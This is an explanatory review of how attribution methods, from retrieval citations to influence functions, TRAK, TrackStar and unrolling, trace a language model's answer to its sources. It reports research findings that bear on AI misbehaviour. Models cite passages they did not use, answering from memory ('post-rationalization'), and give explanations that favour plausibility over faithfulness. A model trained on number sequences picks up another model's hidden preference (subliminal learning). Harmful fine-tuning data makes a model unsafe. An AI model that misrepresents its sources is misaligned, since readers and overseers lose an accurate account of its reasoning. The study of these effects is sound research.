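# Can attribution methods faithfully show which sources shaped a language model's answer?

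## What does it mean for a source to shape an answer?

Attribution means tracing a language model's answer back to the documents that shaped it. A lawyer may want to check the passages that a generated filing relies on. A developer may want to find the training text that caused an error, and a writer may want payment because a model learned from their books. All of them ask which sources shaped the answer, but they do not all mean the same thing by "shaped", and a method that suits one of them can mislead another.

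### Two routes from a document to an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is given the tokens before it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) writes the probability of token $t_i$ as $p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$. To answer a question, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and many attribution methods measure or estimate how this probability changes when a source changes.

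The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. At each step, training runs the model on a batch of documents and computes a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. It then shifts the weights slightly so that the loss falls. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, give the standard form of one step:

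$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $B_t$ is the batch, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on document $z$ rises fastest. Large models are often trained on each document only once. The document's contribution is then a single small change spread across the weights, which every later step changes further, and the finished weights contain no record of which document caused which change. A model's parametric knowledge is the information it can produce from its weights, with no document in the prompt.

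A source can shape an answer much more directly when it is in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, retrieved the five or ten that best matched a question, and gave these to a text generator called BART along with the question. To show that the documents mattered, they asked the system about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018, using either a 2016 or a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy, but only 12% with the 2018 copy.

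The system still draws on its weights when it has passages to use, though. Among real search queries for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, it answered 11.8% correctly. Passages and weights can even both contribute to a single book title. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, a passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the choice of the word "Sun", and after that no passage mattered more than another. BART on its own could complete the title from its opening words, so the passage guided the choice of book and the weights supplied the rest of the title.

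Newer designs make this distinction even less clear. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a way to distill retrieved information into a trained memory, so that text that once had to be in the prompt continues to influence answers through parameters after it is removed.

### Resemblance, support, cause and credit

Calling a document the source of an answer may mean that it resembles the answer, that it supports the answer, that it caused the answer, or that its author deserves credit. For any two of these claims, one can be true while the other is false.

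Resemblance is the easiest to establish. OLMoTrace, a tool from Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), searches the 4.6 trillion tokens on which an open model was trained and returns word-for-word matches with an answer in under five seconds. In one demonstration, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The fan fiction isn't evidence for the line, which makes no claim about the world that a source could back up. The match doesn't settle credit either, since anyone who wants to credit the inventor of hobbits will name Tolkien instead. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes or as supporting evidence.

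Subliminal learning is the clearest example of a source shaping an answer it doesn't resemble. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiment. Researchers prompted one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model on the numbers. The second model sometimes named cats as its favourite animal too, although its training data never mentioned them. The paper's title ties the effect to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights, so the effect may not be general. But one instance is enough to show that a search for similar text can miss a cause completely.

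Support has a fairly settled meaning. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, asked human raters whether the source fully supported all the information in the answer. This question doesn't concern the model. On this basis, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish corroborative attribution, which identifies documents that support an answer, from contributive attribution, which identifies training documents that helped produce it. If a different model gave the same answer, the same documents would corroborate it. For example, a web page published this morning may fully support the answer "3,475 kilometers" to a question about the moon's diameter, but it can't have caused that answer if the model finished training last year and never retrieved the page.

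A source can support an answer without deserving credit for it. If someone plagiarises an encyclopedia paragraph, the copy supports an answer as well as the original does, so citing the copy would satisfy a fact-checker. But it would wrong the original author, because authors have a right not to see someone else named for their work. This is one of the moral rights that *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) traces to Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the international copyright treaty.

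Influencing an answer is different from deserving credit for it. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attribution as acknowledgment, which can include contributors whose data neither resembles nor influences a given output. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which concerns diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators, cautions that a high influence score does not by itself establish copying or a right to compensation. Measurements of influence can inform decisions about who deserves credit, but people still have to choose the rule for assigning it, which is a question about norms.

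### When is a citation faithful?

A citation in a generated answer invites the reader to believe two things at once: that the passage supports the sentence, and that the sentence came from the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, turned this into a definition. Let $A$ be the set of documents that the system retrieved as context, $s$ a statement in the answer, and $a$ the document cited for it. The citation is faithful if

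- $a$ belongs to $A$,
- $a$ supports $s$, and
- $a$ causally affected $s$.

The requirement that $a$ belong to $A$ excludes systems that look for a source only after the model has answered. In one design that Bohnet and colleagues compared, the model answers without any documents, and a search engine then finds a passage containing the answer. Such a citation may be very useful to a reader, but it cannot be faithful, because the passage was not in the prompt when the model wrote the answer.

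Under this definition, a faithful attribution must also name a source that supports the statement. If a passage led the model to make a statement that the passage does not contain, attributing the statement to it is unfaithful, even though the passage was a cause. For methods that score influence but not support, only the causal part of the definition matters, so an attribution is faithful if the source had the effect attributed to it.

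Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The prompt contains one document stating that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and another stating that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document about the capital. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced the answer from knowledge already stored in its weights and attached the document because the two agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. The reader sees the same sentence and citation in both cases, so both will pass any check that compares the sentence with the document. Post-rationalization becomes visible in the output only when the citation is wrong, for instance when the model cites the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin".

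Telling the cases apart therefore takes an intervention. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that any faithful citation must meet:

1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement by a different path, such as another document or its own memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

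We can apply the first condition by editing the document to say that the capital of Germany is Bonn. If the answer changes to "Bonn", the document controlled the answer. If it remains "Berlin", the model may never have used the document, or it may have used the original text and fallen back on memory once the edited text looked wrong. The condition permits this fallback, and the output alone doesn't show which happened.

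Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) made this kind of edit on a large scale in *Cited but Unused*. They replaced a value, typically a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the answer kept the original value, they counted it as coming from memory. Across six open models, all small by current standards, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test this way came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages.

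For a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of "memory" answers was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. If the model had never used the passage, this distance would not have affected its answers, so it seems to have answered from memory in some cases because the passage was implausible. About a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter model's records contained both the passage's value and the value learned in training, along with an objection that the source seemed wrong, a response the design had not allowed for.

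Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition themselves, by planting cited phrases in other documents. They acknowledge that this condition has a weakness, because it assumes that extra text doesn't change the model's internal process. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a citation can meet both and still misrepresent how the model produced its answer.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

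Like other explanations of a model's output, a citation can be convincing without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They imagined a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for a model's decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using the system would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but none of the highlights would show the model's actual reasons.

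Human judgment therefore cannot measure faithfulness, though many evaluations rely on it. If people already knew how the model reached its output, they would not need an explanation. Since they don't, they can only rate how reasonable the explanation looks. A supporting citation looks very reasonable, so readers who check it and find agreement learn something about the statement but almost nothing about where it came from. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that models' explanations of their own answers lean towards the plausible by default because of how developers train them.

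Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to judge how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. They did not expect a perfectly faithful explanation, because an explanation simplifies and so must go wrong on some inputs. Their standard seems right for attribution too, but it is hard to apply. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and must rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests lead to different conclusions.

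### Causes as counterfactuals

Most of those tests share one idea. To say that a document caused an answer is to say that without the document the answer would have been different. This is a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened, and it has the great advantage that a researcher can sometimes make the change and look. (It runs into trouble when several documents would each have been enough.)

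Worledge and colleagues contrast two ways to define whether an answer is different without a document. One compares the model's loss on the original answer with and without the document. The other compares the meanings of the answers the model gives with and without it. Suppose that removing a document changes an answer about the moon's diameter from "3,475 kilometers" to "3,475,000 meters". The loss on the original wording may rise sharply, even though the meaning is the same. If the answer instead becomes "At least 3,000 kilometers", it has lost information, so the document counts as a contributor under the second definition. Existing methods mostly use the loss because it is smooth and easy to compute.

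"Without the document" is ambiguous too, and here the choice makes a larger difference.

When a researcher deletes a passage from the prompt and runs the model again, the model's weights stay the same. If the model already learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, deleting a passage that says so may change the answer very little, even though the model needed some training document to learn it.

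In a different experiment, the researcher removes the document from the batch in which it appeared at one training step, keeps the rest of the sequence as it was, and lets training continue. Wang and colleagues show that the result depends on which documents come later. An early document about quantum computing keeps more of its influence if it remains one of only a few on the subject than if many similar documents follow, since those can teach the model the same things.

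Removing a source from the whole training set means retraining the model on everything else. If the corpus contains three copies of a text, this removes all of them, whereas removing the text from one training step leaves two. Retraining also introduces chance, because a new run may start from different random weights. *MAGIC* (2025) therefore distinguishes how this specific model would have behaved if trained on different data from how a newly trained model would behave.

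These versions can pick out different documents. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared them on a clothing-image classifier small enough for them to calculate the quantities accurately. The rankings of influential examples changed when they varied the behaviour measured, the change made to the training data, or the training process that followed. In one comparison, the effect of a single training update was nearly uncorrelated with the effect of slightly reweighting an example and letting the model settle into a new optimum. Two attribution methods can therefore produce nearly unrelated rankings even if each accurately measures what it is meant to measure, so a claim that a document influenced an answer is incomplete unless it specifies what removing the document means.

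### Measuring one removal, and many

The simplest causal measure is the leave-one-out effect. Let $f(S)$ be a number describing the answer, such as its log-probability, when the set of sources $S$ is present. The effect of source $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(S) - f(S \setminus \{i\})$$

that is, the change when source $i$ goes and everything else stays. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls it the oldest of the influence measures it surveys and traces it to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who knew it as case deletion diagnostics. Measuring it for $n$ sources takes $n+1$ runs. With five passages in a prompt, that means running the model six times. For training data it means training $n+1$ models, and the model that OLMoTrace searches behind has about 3.2 billion training documents.

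Nobody will do that, so practical methods estimate effects, and the estimates need a test. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the one now in common use, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They reasoned that scores that measure influence should predict what happens when the sources change. The test draws many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. For a given answer, it predicts each model's output by adding up the method's scores for the documents in that model's subset, then compares the predictions with the actual outputs. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the two, averaged over many test examples. An LDS of 1 means that the predictions put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means no relation.

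Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the same score to sources in a prompt, which requires no retraining. Suppose a prompt contains four passages, and an attribution method scores them A = 6, B = 3, C = 2 and D = 0. For each of five random pairs of passages, a tester deletes the other two and records the probability of the original answer.

| Passages kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured probability | Measured rank |
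|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| A, C | 8 | 2 | 0.70 | 3 |
| A, D | 6 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 |
| B, C | 5 | 4 | 0.30 | 4 |
| C, D | 2 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |

The ranks differ by one in two rows, so the squared differences add up to 2. With $m = 5$ subsets, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{m(m^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{120} = 0.9$$

The method has done well here, but rank correlation does not measure the size of effects, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. The result would also be 0.9 if the measured probabilities were 0.52, 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, in which case the passages would hardly matter.

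According to the same paper, individual scores cannot capture every joint effect. Suppose that an answer needs one fact found in both A and B, and another found in both C and D. The pairs A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D produce the answer, while A–B and C–D fail. Adding up individual scores cannot rank all the working pairs above the failing ones. To rank A–D above A–B, a method must score D higher than B, but to rank B–C above C–D, it must score B higher than D. A low LDS can therefore mean that the sources work in combination, and that no method that adds up separate scores could have done better.

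Training is also random, so two models trained on the same subset will differ somewhat, and this noise lowers the correlation even when the scores are good. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore defines the target as the expected output over the randomness of training, and derives corrections for the noise that remains. Park and colleagues put the number of models needed for a usable estimate at 100 to 500. That is far fewer than one per document, but still infeasible for a large language model, so most of the direct evidence on training data comes from small models.

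## How do influence functions estimate what a training document did?

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training document without retraining the model. They use calculus to work out how the finished model's weights, and then its answers, would shift if that document counted slightly more or less in training. Hampel introduced the idea in 1974 in robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual data points can move an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning.

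### The derivation

The method needs the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The Hessian is a square table with an entry for every pair of weights, and it measures the curvature of the loss. The lower the curvature in a given direction, the farther the weights can move that way from the minimum before the loss rises much.

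Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ documents:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, z_i)$$

At the lowest point the slope is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. Now give one document $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training would minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(\theta, z)$ instead. The minimum moves by some amount $\Delta$, and the slope at the new minimum is again zero:

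$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla \ell(\hat\theta + \Delta, z) = 0$$

For a small move, the slope of $R$ at the new point is its slope at the old point, which was zero, plus the curvature times the distance moved, $H\Delta$. The gradient of $z$ changes slightly too, but $\epsilon$ multiplies that change, and we can ignore the product of two small numbers. What remains is $H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla\ell(\hat\theta, z) \approx 0$, which gives

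$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$$

The last step carries this move over to a query $q$, which for a language model is a prompt together with the answer under study. The loss on $q$ changes by its own gradient times the move. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence of $z$ on $q$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = -\nabla \ell(\hat\theta, q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$$

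A negative value means that more weight on $z$ would lower the loss on the answer, making the answer more probable. Deleting $z$ changes its weight by $-1/n$, so it changes the query's loss by about $-\mathcal{I}(z,q)/n$. Some papers define influence by deletion and drop the minus sign.

The query's gradient shows which weights the answer is sensitive to. The document's gradient shows how further training on the document would change the finished model, and it is large when the model predicts the document badly. A document that taught the model a fact well can therefore have a small gradient on the token that states the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the usual loss, whose gradient for each token contains a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct next token. If $p$ is 0.99,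 the factor shrinks the gradient to a hundredth. Yu and colleagues remove the factor by taking gradients of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead.

The inverse Hessian between the two gradients accounts for all the other documents. Koh and Liang describe it as the other documents' resistance to the removal of $z$. If a document pushes the weights in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrains, the weights move far. For example, a model might have two weights, with curvature 8 along the first and 1 along the second. The query has gradient $(1, 1)$, document A has $(4, 0)$ and document B has $(0, 2)$. The dot product with the query's gradient is 4 for A and 2 for B. Dividing each document's gradient by the curvature first changes the scores to 0.5 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks higher.

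The inverse Hessian can change a document's estimated effect from helpful to harmful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given 7, because pixel values are never negative and so the overlap between two images can't be negative either. When they included it, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

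### A worked example

A simple example is fitting a single number $\theta$ to the data 0, 2 and 10, with half the squared distance as the loss. The best fit is the mean, 4, and we want to know how the 10 affected it.

The gradient of the loss at a data point $z$ is $\theta - z$, so for the 10 it is $4 - 10 = -6$. The Hessian of the average loss is 1. Giving the 10 extra weight $\epsilon$ therefore moves the fit by about $6\epsilon$. Removing the 10 corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/3$, so the estimated shift is $-2$, from 4 to 2. Refitting on just 0 and 2 gives their mean, 1.

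For a query at 0, the loss is $\frac{1}{2} \times 4^2 = 8$ before the removal and $\frac{1}{2} \times 1^2 = 0.5$ after it, a change of $-7.5$. The influence estimate of this change is the query's gradient, 4, times the estimated move, $-2$, which gives $-8$.

| | True value | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fit after removing 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Change in the fit | −3 | −2 |
| Change in the query's loss | −7.5 | −8 |

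Two errors partly cancel, which makes the loss estimate look more accurate than the method is. First, the influence function underestimates how far the fit moves. The exact change is $6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, but the influence function keeps only the $6\epsilon$. The denominator is needed because the 10 contributed a third of the curvature that held the fit in place, so removing it lets the fit move further. Second, the method treats the loss as a straight line with slope 4, but the real curve flattens as the fit approaches 0. A fit of 2 would have lowered the loss by only 6, whereas the straight line gives a drop of 8.

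Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. With a thousand copies of each number, removing one 10 moves the mean by $-0.0020007$, and the estimate is $-0.002$. Some formulas also correct for the missing denominator. Park and colleagues built TRAK on one such leave-one-out formula, but dropped the correction from the final method after finding that it had little effect on the scores.

### The assumptions, and which ones language models break

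Estimating a mean satisfies all of the derivation's assumptions except that the change is small. The loss has a single minimum, the fitted value is exactly at that minimum, and the curvature there is positive. For language models, the change is typically small, but the other assumptions mostly fail.

The derivation holds for a tiny $\epsilon$. Removing one document from a corpus of hundreds of millions is a very small change, but removing every copy of a text, or everything by one author, may not be. Because the formula depends on the model not changing much, Koh and Liang left open how to handle removing a whole group.

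The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, where $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. This fails when developers stop training early, as they do to save money and avoid overfitting. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out that stopping early also makes it harder to compare influence estimates with retraining. If someone removes a document from an unfinished model's data and continues training, much of the change in the weights comes from the extra training, not from removing the document. The paper argues that an influence estimate is more useful here because it excludes the effect of the extra training.

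The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum and positive curvature in every direction. A large network has many sets of weights that fit its data about equally well. In some directions the loss is flat, so the Hessian has no inverse, just as zero has none. In others the curvature is negative, and dividing by it would reverse the sign of the estimated change in the weights.

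The standard fix is to replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton Hessian $G$, a related matrix that has no negative curvature for the usual losses, and then add a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping. Damping makes the inverse exist, but it can also change the ranking. In the two-weight example, damping of 8 changes the scores to $4/16 = 0.25$ for A and $2/9 \approx 0.22$ for B, so A ranks above B again. As damping increases, the ranking gets closer to one that ignores curvature.

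Bae, Ng and colleagues found that the repaired formula approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how an existing model, whether or not it has finished training, would change if one document were given a different weight and the model were penalised for departing from its current predictions on the training data and from its current parameters. This local adjustment may differ from the result of training a new model without the document.

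The formula also doesn't account for the order of training. Developers usually pretrain a chat model on a huge corpus and then train it further on much smaller sets of examples. Influence functions computed on the combined data assume that the final weights are optimal for all of it, but the later training may have made the model worse on the earlier data.

### Why exact computation is impossible

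Even with the theory repaired, nobody can evaluate the formula directly for a large model. A model with $p$ weights has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. For 52 billion weights, that is about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, or roughly ten billion terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of $p^3$ operations.

Koh and Liang avoided storing the matrix. The formula needs only the product of $H^{-1}$ with the query's gradient $v$, and software can multiply $H$ by a vector without storing $H$. One algorithm, LiSSA, approximates the product by repeating the update $r_j = v + (I - H)\,r_{j-1}$. With a single weight, $H = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2, which is $1/0.5$. The same result works for every training document, so each query needs this calculation only once. But each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and *Revisiting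 Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) puts the number of steps at hundreds to thousands.

The second large computation is the training documents' gradients. Calculating them for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did, and a simple implementation repeats the work for each query. Practical methods differ mainly in how they reduce the compute needed for these two steps.

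### Leaving curvature out

The approximation that takes the least computation treats the curvature as if it were the same in every direction. A document's influence is then the dot product of its gradient with the query's, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) includes this method, called gradient similarity, in its comparison of influence approximations. Gradient similarity is the method that puts A first in the two-weight example.

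TracIn uses the same dot product but gets to it from a different question. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, asked how much the loss on the query fell each time training used the document. If each step uses one document, adding up these changes over all documents gives exactly the total fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. For a single small step on document $z$, the fall is approximately

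$$\eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. The reasoning needs no minimum and no Hessian. On a small digit classifier, the correlation between this approximation and the actual change in loss at each step was 0.978.

Replaying every step of a long run is impractical, so the practical version adds up the dot products at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. Garima and colleagues found that scores from one checkpoint in the middle of the run tracked the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint, when the loss had flattened and the gradients were small. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, lists reliance on selected checkpoints as a possible source of error.

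TracIn also doesn't track what happens to a change after the training step that made it. If training on later documents undoes a document's effect, the document keeps its credit. If the corpus contains two copies of a text, TracIn can credit both, even though deleting either one alone might change nothing.

### Factoring the curvature

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the Hessian but gives it a simpler structure. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million.

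The approximation first treats the layers as independent, which breaks one large matrix into a block for each layer. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of the input to that weight and the slope of the loss at the output the weight feeds. If inputs and slopes vary independently, two small matrices can replace the block, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the slopes do. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would have a trillion entries. The two small matrices have a million entries each, and inverting them separately is enough to invert the block.

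The approximation described so far is K-FAC. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions given by the two small matrices but remeasures the curvature along each one from the model's gradients. Damping then only requires adding $\lambda$ to each measured value.

Grosse and colleagues handled the training gradients in two ways. One was to compute them only for the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They warn that this filter hides the most interesting cases, in which a document influences an answer without sharing its vocabulary. The other was to compress the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once, then compute each training gradient once and compare it with all of them. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. They also limited the calculation to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the weights,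 and treated the attention layers as fixed, so their scores omit any influence that passes through the attention weights.

More computation cannot remove the errors that come from the factored structure itself. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the Hessian for this reason. Its method moves the weights randomly near their trained values and records the losses on the document and the query as they move. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the document counts as influential. This captures more of the shape of the loss than a single curvature matrix does, and it works for any type of layer, but random sampling around a large network's weights has its own biases. According to the paper's analysis, the method takes less compute than EK-FAC for a few queries and more for many.

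### Projecting the gradients

TRAK and TrackStar compare shrunken versions of the gradients. Multiplying a gradient by a suitable random matrix reduces it from billions of numbers to thousands while nearly preserving its dot products with other gradients. This also makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert.

Park and colleagues derive TRAK by replacing the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights. The approximated model is a logistic regression, a simple classifier, with each document's projected gradient as an input. Statisticians already had a good formula for estimating how leaving out one training example changes a logistic regression. TRAK applies this formula to several models trained on random subsets of the data, averages the results to reduce the effects of chance in training, and sets small scores to zero. Training those extra models is the difficult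 part for a large language model.

TrackStar works with a single model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, process each gradient as follows:

1. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already estimated, so that a few extreme weights don't dominate.
2. Project the result down to 65,536 numbers.
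3. Correct for curvature, using a matrix estimated partly from training documents and partly from the queries.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

The score is the dot product of two such vectors. Including the queries in the third step reduces the weight of whatever they all share. Without the queries, questions built on a common template tended to retrieve documents that resembled the template. The scaling in the fourth step stops documents with very large gradients from topping every list, but a high score now marks a document that affects this query a lot relative to its effect on the model as a whole. The score therefore no longer estimates how large a change deleting the document would cause.

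Since a document's vector doesn't depend on the query, Chang and colleagues could compute it once and store it for all later queries. They did this for an 8-billion-parameter model and its entire training corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million documents. The stored vectors contain about 24 trillion numbers in total.

### Following the training run

Unrolling methods treat the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiate the final weights with respect to the weight on one document, so they don't assume that training reached a minimum. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that when training uses the document at step $k$, the document's gradient shifts the model's weights. Every later step multiplies that shift by $I - \eta H$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $H$ is the curvature at that step.

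Later training gradually shrinks the shift a document caused in the model's weights. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step shrinks the shift by 10%, so about 0.5% remains after 50 steps. In a flatter direction, with a curvature of 0.01, 95% remains after 50 steps. A document's effect therefore depends on when it appeared in training and on how strongly later training constrains the weights it changed.

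If training returns to the document repeatedly and the curvature $h$ stays constant, the remaining effects of those visits add up to $\eta\,(1 + (1-\eta h) + (1-\eta h)^2 + \dots) = 1/h$, which is the inverse curvature in the influence function formula. If training stops early, this sum is still incomplete in the flat directions. Bae, Lin and colleagues show that stopping early has much the same effect as damping with $\lambda = 1/(\eta T)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $T$ is the number of steps. Researchers can therefore calculate $\lambda$ from the length of the run instead of tuning it by hand.

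Exact unrolling must keep the weights from every training step in memory. As of 2024, Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no one who had applied it to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their own method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments and assumes that gradients and curvature stay roughly constant within each. It therefore needs only a few checkpoints. With six, the number used in their experiments, it takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. The segments can match the stages of training, so SOURCE can estimate what a pretraining document still contributes after fine-tuning, which the classical formula cannot do.

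MAGIC also follows the training run and is meant to estimate the effect of removing a document more accurately. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC and SOURCE out of their 2026 comparison because neither scales well to large numbers of queries.

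## Do influence scores predict what happens when the model is retrained?

An influence score predicts how the probability of an answer would change if the model were retrained without a particular document. Removing a high-scoring document should make the answer less probable, and by more than removing a low-scoring one would. Few people can afford to retrain a large model to test this, but researchers can do it with small models and short training runs, then compare the results with the predictions.

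### Early doubts

In the first comparisons on deep networks, influence scores predicted the results of retraining poorly. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) cites *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) as reporting that influence functions cannot accurately predict the result of leave-one-out retraining.

In 2022, Bae, Ng and colleagues split the gap between an influence estimate and a retrained model into five parts. Three of them made up most of the gap. Retraining starts from new random weights, while the estimate describes an adjustment to the existing ones; damping keeps the estimated weights close to where they were; and the original model usually hasn't reached a minimum. The other two, treating the change as linear and inverting the curvature only approximately, mattered much less. So the estimates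 can closely match the proximal Bregman response function, which describes a local adjustment of an existing model, and still fail to predict what a model retrained without the document would do.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested these doubts on language models with 7 billion parameters in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama2-7b with LoRA on 20 harmful requests and answers mixed with harmless ones. After fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, the model gave harmful responses to 0.48% of test requests. Fine-tuning on a mixture raised this to 90.48%, so the harmful examples, as a group, clearly caused the change. Yet when they made up 8% of the data, two of the influence methods ranked a harmful example first for fewer than 1% of the harmful answers, and another did so for 7.3%. A simpler method, comparing the model's internal representations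 of the texts, did so for 97.7%.

This test assumes that each harmful example mattered more than any harmless one, which the experiment did not check by leaving out one example at a time. But the group's effect was so large that it is hard to defend scores that don't reflect it.

Li and colleagues propose three causes. First, with LoRA, damping can outweigh the curvature, which reduces the formula to gradient similarity. Consistent with this, the methods with and without a Hessian scored much alike. Second, gradients become less reliable as training converges. Third, changes in the weights don't track changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful data moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This third argument seems the weakest, because distance ignores direction. An influence score multiplies the change in the weights by the query's gradient,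 so two changes of equal size can produce very different scores.

### When the formula assumes the wrong optimizer

Some of the error arises because the formulas describe a kind of training that developers rarely use. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this error for methods that follow the training run. They replayed training with one example missing from one update and recorded how the loss on a query changed. The original run and the replay started from the same weights and stopped at the same step, which avoided several of the gaps that Bae, Ng and colleagues found.

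Deng and colleagues sort the errors by origin:

- Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match the training procedure.
- Algorithm errors come from approximations in the formula.
- System errors come from rounding and from small variations in how the hardware carries out calculations. These affect the retrained model too, and they turned out to be small.

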